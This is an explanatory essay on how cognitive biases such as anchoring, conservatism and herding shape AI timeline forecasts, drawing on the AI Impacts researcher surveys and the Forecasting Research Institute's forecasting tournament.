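# How forecasters anchor on AI timelines, and how advocates communicate uncertain ones

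## What a timeline forecast is, and what anchoring means

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on society. Most published timelines are for either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though forecasters define it slightly differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Academic researchers, forecasting panels, heads of AI companies and campaigners have all forecast dates for one or the other, ranging from a year or two ahead to past 2100.

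People act on these dates. A government would have time to commission studies and pass laws in the ordinary way if it expected AGI in 2060, but not if it expected AGI in three years.

Critics make two main complaints about AI timelines. Some think forecasters are too slow to change their estimates because they assume the world will go on much as it has and give too little weight to evidence. Others think advocates of urgency lose the public's trust by giving early dates that pass without event, and won't have that trust when they need it. Each complaint is partly a claim about psychology, and the relevant psychology predates the argument about AI. Its central term is anchoring, the tendency of a final estimate to stay too close to the number or expectation a person started with.

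### A spread of dates

Strictly speaking, a timeline is a probability distribution that gives, for each year, the chance that the event will have happened by then. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, and leaves the last 20% for "later or never". Her median date is 2045, the year by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Her range from 2030 to 2100 holds 70% of the probability, and the rest, at either end, is called the tail.

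A second forecaster has the same median but is much more confident, giving a 10% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2050. A newspaper that printed only medians would show the two in agreement. But for anyone who has to prepare, the early tail can matter more than the median. If the question is whether to have an emergency plan ready by 2030, the first forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance of needing it and the second sees almost none.

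Other summaries also mislead. The single most likely year can fall well before the median. A forecaster who gives "never" some probability has no average date. A median that assumes the event will happen is earlier than one that does not. If the first forecaster answers only for the case where AGI arrives by 2100, her median is the year in which her running total reaches 40%, half of the total 80%. If the chance rises evenly between 2030 and 2045, that year is about 2041, four years earlier than her original median, even though her beliefs have not changed.

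The definition of the event can move the forecast date much further. Suppose a researcher expects AI to be capable of every desk job by 2035, expects firms to have handed over half of those jobs by 2050, and expects robots fit for plumbing and nursing by 2065. If someone asks her when "human-level AI" will come, she could truthfully give any of these dates, which span thirty years. Anyone comparing two forecasts therefore has to check that they concern the same event, and some apparent disagreements disappear once the definitions are matched. A loose definition also lets almost any forecaster later claim to have been right.

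### Anchoring and how to measure it

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Then they asked for the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

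People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in rising order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few terms and adjusted upward, but not nearly enough. A forecaster who works through the early steps of a long calculation about AI progress and guesses the rest could make the same mistake.

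Psychologists have offered two main explanations for anchoring. The older one, which Tversky and Kahneman favoured, is that people start at the anchor and adjust in the right direction but stop too soon. The other, which gained ground in the 1990s, is that the anchor changes which facts come to mind, and people base their estimates on those facts. Someone asked whether AGI will come before or after 2100 may think of failed predictions and of robots that cannot fold laundry, but if the year is 2028, they may think of the latest model release. More time and effort should help if the problem is insufficient adjustment, but if it is a biased sample of evidence, forecasters need to search deliberately for facts that count against the anchor.

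Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), worked out a way to measure the effect. One group, the calibration group, estimates a quantity with no anchor. The experimenters then take two anchors from the spread of that group's answers, at the 15th and 85th percentiles, so that one is low and the other high without either being absurd. New participants judge whether the true value lies above or below one of these anchors, and then give an estimate. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two groups' answers with the gap between their anchors:

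anchoring index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

The same calculation works for dates. Suppose that people who see no anchor give a median date of 2052 for AGI. The experimenter asks one group whether AGI will come before or after 2035, and another whether it will come before or after 2075. The low-anchor group then gives a median of 2045, and the high-anchor group gives 2061. The medians are 16 years apart and the anchors are 40 years apart, so the index is 16/40, or 0.4.

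First-hand knowledge does not fully protect people from anchoring. *What have I just done?*, a later paper on anchoring and self-knowledge, found that anchors swayed people's judgments even of their own recent behaviour.

Anchoring may also make the range too narrow. In the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave a low value and a high value, with a 1% chance, in their view, that the truth was below the first and a 1% chance that it was above the second. The truth should have fallen outside those limits 2% of the time, but in most of the studies it did so about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this at least partly to people starting from their best guess and adjusting too little. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. The two researchers asked one group to name values at odds of 9 to 1, then gave the median values to a second group and asked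 for the odds. The second group's median answer was 3 to 1. Answers to surveys about AI similarly depend on wording.

### Staying close to the starting point for good reason

A forecaster who ends near where she started may have done nothing wrong. A base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, is a reasonable place to start. The difficulty is in adjusting the forecast from there.

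Suppose a forecaster estimates that about one in ten comparable technological goals were achieved within fifteen years. She starts with a 10% chance of AGI in the next fifteen years, or odds of 1 to 9. Then AI systems begin to finish software projects that take a skilled engineer a week. She judges this result six times more likely if AGI is less than fifteen years away than otherwise. Using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, she multiplies her odds by six to get 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. A second, independent result that is three times more likely if AGI is that close than otherwise raises her odds to 18 to 9, or 67%.

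Her low starting point did no harm because she updated fully on the evidence. A colleague who also starts at 10%, accepts her likelihood ratios of six and three, and still ends at 20% is anchored. But suppose he thinks software is unusually easy for machines to learn, so the first result is only one and a half times as likely if AGI is near. His odds should then rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. If he also thinks the second result reflects the same skill as the first, it should hardly move him further. From the outside, his caution looks just like anchoring. Telling the two apart requires knowing how strong the evidence is, and people who disagree about timelines very often disagree about that.

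Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes a related complaint that researchers use the word "anchoring" too loosely. He discusses two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which participants predicted whether students would pass a course, with help from a computer model's predictions. The experimenters said the model was 85% accurate, but in the trials that counted it was right only about 60% of the time, and participants often followed it into error. Rastogi and colleagues interpreted this as anchoring bias. Collins thinks the participants were using a sensible prior belief that the experimenters had given them. He also points out that whatever made people less likely to follow wrong advice in the second experiment also made them less likely to follow right advice. In another experiment he cites, people who could alter ten of a model's forecasts made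 them worse on average by adjusting them too much.

The objection is a serious one for nearly every anchor in AI forecasting. A survey median or a date given by the head of an AI laboratory carries some information, so moving towards it is not in itself a mistake. The objection does not apply to the wheel of fortune, because a number from a rigged wheel carries no information about the United Nations.

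### Growth, evidence and reputation

Anchoring is one of several things that can keep a forecast from changing. Another is people's difficulty with exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people the first five years of such a series and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct figure. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the typical error as equivalent to using about a fifth of the true exponent when people read numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they read a graph.

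In their illustration, an index runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975 and reaches 22,026 if continued to 1980. Someone who extrapolates from 1975 with a fifth of the true exponent, and makes no other error, predicts about 400 for 1980. In a timeline forecast, the same person would predict that the index reaches 22,026 in 2000 instead of 1980, because at that slower pace it would take twenty-five years from 1975.

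The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020 that had already passed. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

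Most real-world growth eventually slows, so people who expect a curve to bend are often right, but the question in the 1977 experiments told participants to assume that nothing would stop the trend. The error also depended on how the series was presented. Students underestimated much less when Timmers and Wagenaar had them extrapolate falling series. When asked in what year a falling series would reach a given level, even the weaker students typically said 1982 at the latest, and the correct answer was always 1980. Doubling times may also help. One question in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* begins with 974 infected people and asks when the total will reach a million. Some participants read that cases grew by 9% a day, and others that they doubled every 8 days. With the second wording, a reader can count ten doublings and get 80 days.

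In psychology, conservatism means revising an opinion less than the evidence warrants. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments that compared people's revised probabilities with those from Bayes's theorem. People usually revised too little. More data did not eliminate the shortfall, which was greater when each piece of evidence was strong. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, added that opinion change was orderly and usually proportional to what the theorem prescribes. For example, if the forecaster with the two AI results gave each result half its proper weight (on the logarithmic scale, where evidence adds up), she would finish at 32% instead of 67%.

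It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. In such experiments the researcher knows how strong each piece of evidence is, but nobody knows that for a new AI system. People also make the opposite error and overreact to evidence. Tversky and Kahneman describe a habit of expecting outcomes as extreme as the evidence in hand, without allowing for regression toward the mean, the tendency of an exceptional result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A forecaster with that habit would respond to one startling demonstration by moving her predicted date too close to the present.

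Concern for reputation can also lead people to copy one another. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gives the classic account, a mathematical model with no experiment behind it. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has some private information, neither knows whether he is a good judge, and each cares only about how employers will rate him afterwards. Under certain conditions, the second manager copies the first and ignores his own information, because good judges in the model tend to see the same thing and employers therefore doubt both managers if they disagree.

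Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that copying does not need even that assumption. To illustrate their argument, suppose everyone starts with a 55% belief that the investment is good, and each manager's private signal is right 60% of the time. The first manager gets a good signal and invests, which raises the second manager's estimate to about 65%. His own signal is bad, which brings it back to 55%. Success is still more likely than failure, so he invests to look clever. He does so even if a failure would cost the investors twice what a success would earn them, in which case they would want him to refuse. Observers see the two managers agree but learn nothing from the second manager's decision.

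Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast this with statistical herding, in which people have no concern for reputation and copy earlier choices because those outweigh their own information. Copying can be sensible for each individual, but it makes the crowd's agreement count for less than its size suggests. Fifty forecasters with similar dates may represent only a handful of independent judgments. AI timelines seem especially prone to reputational herding. Employers can check the results of the managers in the model, but a forecaster who says 2060 may retire before anyone can score her forecast. Until then, others can judge her mainly by how her date compares with everyone else's.

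### Late anchors and early ones

When critics say that slow forecasters are anchored, they usually mean anchored on the conventional expectation that coming decades will resemble recent ones, not on a particular number. Someone who holds this expectation without noticing will treat a late date as the neutral answer and ask for special proof of an early one. A poor feel for exponential growth and a habit of updating too little would both help keep her anchored.

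These mechanisms don't inherently favour late dates. A company leader who tells the press that AGI is two years away supplies an anchor, and so does a community whose members all know each other's median forecasts, particularly when newcomers adopt the shared number out of deference to whoever produced it. Reputational herding works on an early consensus as well as a late one, because someone who says 2070 stands out in a group that expects AGI soon.

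Anchoring on the probability of each part of an argument can also make a forecast too early or too late. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment in which people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which had a 48% chance of winning, to a simple bet with a 50% chance. They also preferred the simple bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance. In both cases, their estimates stayed too close to the chance of drawing red on a single try. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AGI needs seven developments, each of them likely, will tend to date it too early, while one who thinks any one of seven unlikely routes would be enough will tend to date it too late.

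In a laboratory, an experimenter can show which way an anchor pulled people's estimates by giving another group a different anchor. Nobody can do that for a published forecast, so a charge of anchoring against a real forecaster has to rest on indirect signs, such as answers that shift with an irrelevant detail of the question, or revisions that keep going the same way. Someone who gives new evidence its full weight should not be able to predict whether her next revision will be up or down. A long run of revisions in one direction is therefore suspicious, though a forecaster who has reasoned well can also meet a run of surprises that all point the same way.

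## The AI Impacts surveys: one question, answers decades apart

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about their timelines four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the December 2024 results in September 2026. The surveys gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of nearly the same question, and the groups' answers differed by decades. Because the assignment was random, the gap must come from the questions rather than the respondents.

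### Who answered, and what they saw

AI Impacts wrote to every author it could find at leading publication venues, rather than picking experts by reputation. The first two surveys drew on two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and those from 2023 on drew on six venues. Its methods *FAQ* explains that the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts also paid respondents, typically $50, and sent many reminders.

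AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

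When most people don't reply to a survey, those who do may be unusual. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and found little. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject cannot have dominated. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI sooner and were less likely than average to reply, which probably made the survey dates slightly later than the field's actual expectations.

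Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people answered a question about machines doing every task and 774 answered one about machines doing every occupation. Separately, half of all respondents gave years throughout and the other half gave probabilities.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year to get a combined forecast. The survey's "50% date" is the year in which that forecast reaches 50%, which may be a year that no respondent gave.

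### Every task or every occupation

The task question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupation question is about full automation of labour, when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would let them, and to ignore roles such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

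The table shows the combined 50% dates, with the distance from the year of the survey in brackets.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 (37 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) | 56 years |

AI Impacts later made small changes to its code and data cleaning and recalculated the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2060. Its papers therefore describe the date as moving 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

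A gap of 56 years is hard to reconcile with one settled belief. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and explaining the risks to a family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to see what part of the job would still need a surgeon. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, and anyone with a definite view of the future should think it at least as likely by any given year.

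The two questions also differ in that only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering the other question might have been allowing for wars or disasters. But in the combined 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while full automation had less than a 20% chance. For disruption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have had to put the chance of a disaster that stops progress before 2047 at more than 60%.

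In an earlier preprint of the journal paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that respondents may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Another of their results counts against this. They had asked people in the occupation group to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. If physical jobs such as plumbing and roofing had led respondents to give later dates, one would expect them to name those jobs, but they tended to name jobs much like their own. Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought about when firms would adopt the machines, despite the instruction, and nothing in the published results rules that out.

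The order of the questions may matter most. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be especially hard to automate. Respondents to the HLMI question did none of this. The phrase "every task" makes it easy to repeat the mistake that people made with Tversky and Kahneman's marble bets. Respondents may picture a typical task, estimate a date for it, and adjust too little for the hardest tasks. If so, the HLMI dates are the anchored ones, and the full automation dates are closer to what researchers would believe on reflection.

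It is just as easy to argue the opposite. Thinking about surgeons brings to mind hospitals, regulators and nervous patients, which may push respondents' dates into the next century even though the question excludes such obstacles. One piece of evidence favours the earlier date. Grace and her colleagues also asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they began working in it, then projected the rest at the same speed. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But each projection covers a single area, and AI would reach human-level performance in every area only when it did so in the slowest one.

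Secondhand accounts can make the gap seem less odd than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year difference from the 2023 survey but describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition is much less demanding than AI Impacts' own, and under it a long wait between AI that can do most professions and the automation of all labour would be unsurprising.

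### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts varied the form of the question as well as its subject. In the fixed-probabilities wording, it asked people how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years wording, it asked for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a clear probability distribution in mind would give answers consistent with that distribution under either wording.

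In the 2023 survey, researchers' answers depended on the wording of the question. Those asked to name years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, while those asked to name probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34. The fixed-years wording also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. The 17-year gap between the wordings in 2023 was larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI date between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

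*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and showed that the difference was already present in the raw answers, before any curve was fitted. The median answer was 20 years among respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely. Among those asked how likely it would be in 20 years, the median was 30%, and it reached 50% only for the question about 40 years. Single occupations showed the same pattern. For retail sales, half of the respondents asked about 2043 gave a probability of 50% or more, while about 85% of those asked for the 50% date gave a year before 2043.

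This difference resembles the anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with values and odds. They suggested that people who name a value start from their best guess, while people who name odds may start from 50–50 and adjust too little. The HLMI answers only partly fit that explanation. For the people who named years, straight lines between the median answers give a chance of about 23% at 10 years, 50% at 20 years and 77% at 40 years. The people who named probabilities gave 10%, 30% and 50%. Their 40-year figure is closer to even odds, as the explanation predicts, but their 10-year and 20-year figures are further away.

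A pull towards zero would fit all three figures, since zero is a natural starting point for someone who assumes the next decade will look like the last. But the wording may instead have shifted the other group's answers. Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely implies that it will be at some point, and a researcher who had given little thought to "never" may simply have supplied a number. Grace and her colleagues say they do not know which wording is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

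The surveys are consistent with anchoring but don't isolate it, because AI Impacts changed the whole form of the answer, and many things change with that. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter would have to keep the question fixed and vary only the anchor, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did.

Karger and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with some of these features, but about the risk of extinction from AI rather than AI timelines. As AI Impacts describes it, they gave some participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The participants were college graduates, not AI specialists, and those who saw the examples gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than those who did not. The examples and the answer format changed together, so this experiment doesn't isolate the anchor's effect either,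 but it shows how much such estimates may depend on the way the question is asked.

### Always twenty years away

Between 2016 and 2024, these researchers' forecast of the time left until HLMI fell from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18, which brought the expected date forward to 2042. Had it stayed at 45 years, the date would have slipped to 2069. On this measure, their forecasts don't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

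For a while, the forecasts for full automation alone would have suggested that the predicted date keeps receding. The forecast wait grew from 120 years in 2016 to 142 in 2022, so the date moved back by more than the six years that had passed. The wait then fell to 93 years and later to 74.

The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022 and then jumped. That could happen if respondents had discounted gradual progress until a product they could try for themselves made it vivid, but also if 2022 and 2023 really were surprising years. Sampling does not explain the jump, because although AI Impacts invited authors from four extra venues in 2023, those from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample.

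Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, including folding laundry, assembling Lego from instructions and writing a best-selling novel. On average, their 50% dates moved one year earlier, though 11 of the 32 moved later. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the forecast time until HLMI shrank by about a third in the same period. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about AI in general than about specific tasks. Perhaps they had learned something about how broadly the new methods would apply, or perhaps forecasts of vague, distant events change more easily because fewer known facts constrain them.

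All three revisions of the HLMI date moved it earlier, but this is only weak evidence of slow updating, because three revisions are few and the date for full automation moved later once and earlier twice. Many of the raw answers are also round numbers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 survey gave full automation a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 and a 90% chance within 200. The corresponding medians in 2023 were 40, 70 and 100 years. People who answer in decades and centuries can't register a small change of mind, so some apparently sudden shifts may be switches from one round number to the next.

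### One date or a range

Adamczewski mainly objects to how the results are reported after publication. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that readers mostly see the earlier of the two dates that AI Impacts published side by side. A reader with no other information then starts from 2047, without knowing that a slightly different question produced 2116.

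His remedy is to treat the two questions as versions of one and pool the answers with equal weight. He also combines individual forecasts by taking the median probability for each year, where AI Impacts takes the mean. Suppose five researchers put the chance of automation by a certain year at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 35%, pulled up by the two confident answers, and the median is 20%. For a later year they might say 25%, 80%, 90%, 100% and 100%, which gives a mean of 79% and a median of 90%. Taking medians therefore makes early dates look less likely and late ones more likely. (Averaging the years themselves is hopeless. A few respondents wrote such enormous numbers that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years.)

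With these changes, the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski advises against quoting the 50% figure alone. In one sentence, he would say that automation is unlikely by 2048 (20%) but probable by 2103 (80%). With more space, he would add how much the researchers disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

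Researchers may not realise how far apart they are. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI. Of these, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Yet about one in seven respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within seven years, and about as many thought it would take fifty years or more to reach that chance. This is some reason to doubt that reputational herding shapes the survey answers, because people can hardly copy a consensus they have misjudged so badly, and copied answers would be closer together.

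A range is a clear improvement on a single date, but Adamczewski's pooled figure reaches 20% in 2048, seventeen years later than the HLMI answers do under the original method (2031). The difference comes from two choices, pooling the questions, in which he reports "moderate" confidence, and using medians, in which he reports "very low" confidence. He reasonably argues that AI Impacts already blends the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so it has no principled reason not to pool the questions too. But pooling understates near-term risk if the HLMI answers are sounder, and overstates it if the full automation answers are. Printing both sets of answers, with a range for each, would at least show readers that they conflict.

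### Optimists in the sample

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that researchers' dates are biased towards being too early, whereas the suspicion so far has mostly been that they are too late. A person's timeline depends partly on what she knows about AI and partly on her temperament, and people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it. Someone who thought in 2010 that machine learning was a dead end probably took a doctorate in something else. The field therefore contains more optimists than an equally well-informed group chosen at random would, and the effect should be even stronger among those who chose to work on AGI.

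The evidence for this comes from a collection of public predictions held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In that collection, the median dates given by people working on AGI were about two decades earlier than those given by other AI researchers. The figure is rough because the statements made since 2000 came from only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts also concedes that AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know something the others don't. It treats two decades as a probable upper limit on the bias between these groups, and suspects a further bias among AI researchers as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the same problem among the weaknesses of expert surveys, but it cites AI Impacts and adds no separate evidence.

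The large surveys should suffer less from this than a collection of public statements does. They reach anyone who publishes at the main venues, and most of those people do not work on AGI. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area, so many joined when the field was already well funded and successful, and they needed no special faith in human-level machines to do so. Respondents also put full automation in the twenty-second century, which would be odd if optimism had brought them into AI. In any case, selection cannot explain the gaps between wordings, because every version of the question went to a random share of the same people.

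According to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns that its surveys probably also under-represent staff at the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. If these people expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as seems likely, a survey of the whole profession would give a date earlier than 2042. That date wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Staff at these companies see results before anyone else, but they have also chosen, more deliberately than most researchers elsewhere, to work for employers whose stated aim is to build such machines.

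## The Forecasting Research Institute's panels: careful forecasters who were too slow

Few of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had thought hard about when human-level machines would arrive, and none of them earned anything extra for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that studies how to make better predictions, has tried to fix both problems. It recruits people with a record of accurate forecasting as well as specialists, asks them for reasons along with numbers, and rewards accuracy. Its forecasters have still underestimated AI on most of the benchmark questions that have come due. (A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for comparing AI models.)

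### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Eighty of them were superforecasters, who had earned the title in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The other 89 were experts on one of these threats or on existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams within their own group, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

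Accuracy is harder to reward when nobody will know the answer until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback comes so slowly. For its long-range questions, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If she thinks they reason well, her best guess at their answer should be close to her best guess at the truth. But suppose she has better information and privately expects AGI in 2035, while knowing that everyone else expects it in 2060. She earns the reward by predicting 2060, and her information doesn't improve her score unless she can persuade the others. The method therefore risks encouraging something like the reputational herding that Ottaviani and Sørensen described.

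Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* sets out the tournament's forecasts on AGI. One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Another asked when "advanced AI" would arrive, meaning a single publicly known system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions well in many expert fields, solve programming problems of job-interview standard, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

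| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% range for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

These are all medians of small groups. About 30 superforecasters answered each question. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and five answered the question about Bostrom, so the 9% in the top row could have changed a lot if one of them had dropped out.

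After the tournament, the institute sent participants a survey with no rewards attached. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or a change in society just as profound. That is hard to reconcile with a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Other answers contradicted each other. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, even though an extra thirty years cannot make the event less likely. The AI experts' figures were 15% and 5%. Even after months of forecasting practice, participants were susceptible to the wording effects that AI Impacts had found in its surveys.

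### Four months without agreement

Forecasters who expected AGI soon pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers add data and computing power. Some teammates replied that the group was anchoring too much on the recent past and neglecting the longer view. Those who expected a long wait thought the scaling laws might fail, training data might run out, or the last part of the problem might be the hardest. They also cited the poor record of earlier AI predictions. Both sides cited war, which might start an AI arms race or interrupt research.

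These discussions brought the superforecasters closer to one another but not to the AI experts. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the experts' dates rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts, though there were so few experts that one person changing their mind could have caused the increase. The superforecasters may have converged because they heard better arguments, or because they were inclined to trust people like themselves.

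Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views on the threats to humanity, and that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. They note, in support, that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were. The explanation could apply just as well to the superforecasters, because one who says 2060 is no more likely to be embarrassed soon than an expert who predicts disaster by 2100.

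### How the AI questions came out

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have now been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, including four on AI. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result AI achieved.

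| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. If each group is treated as a single forecaster, the strength of the evidence from each result is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'. These ratios are about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the combined evidence would be the product of the ratios, favouring the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast the same few language models improved. If they amount to one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only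 about 3 to 1.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so a general reluctance to expect change doesn't explain why they underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts predicted 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000.

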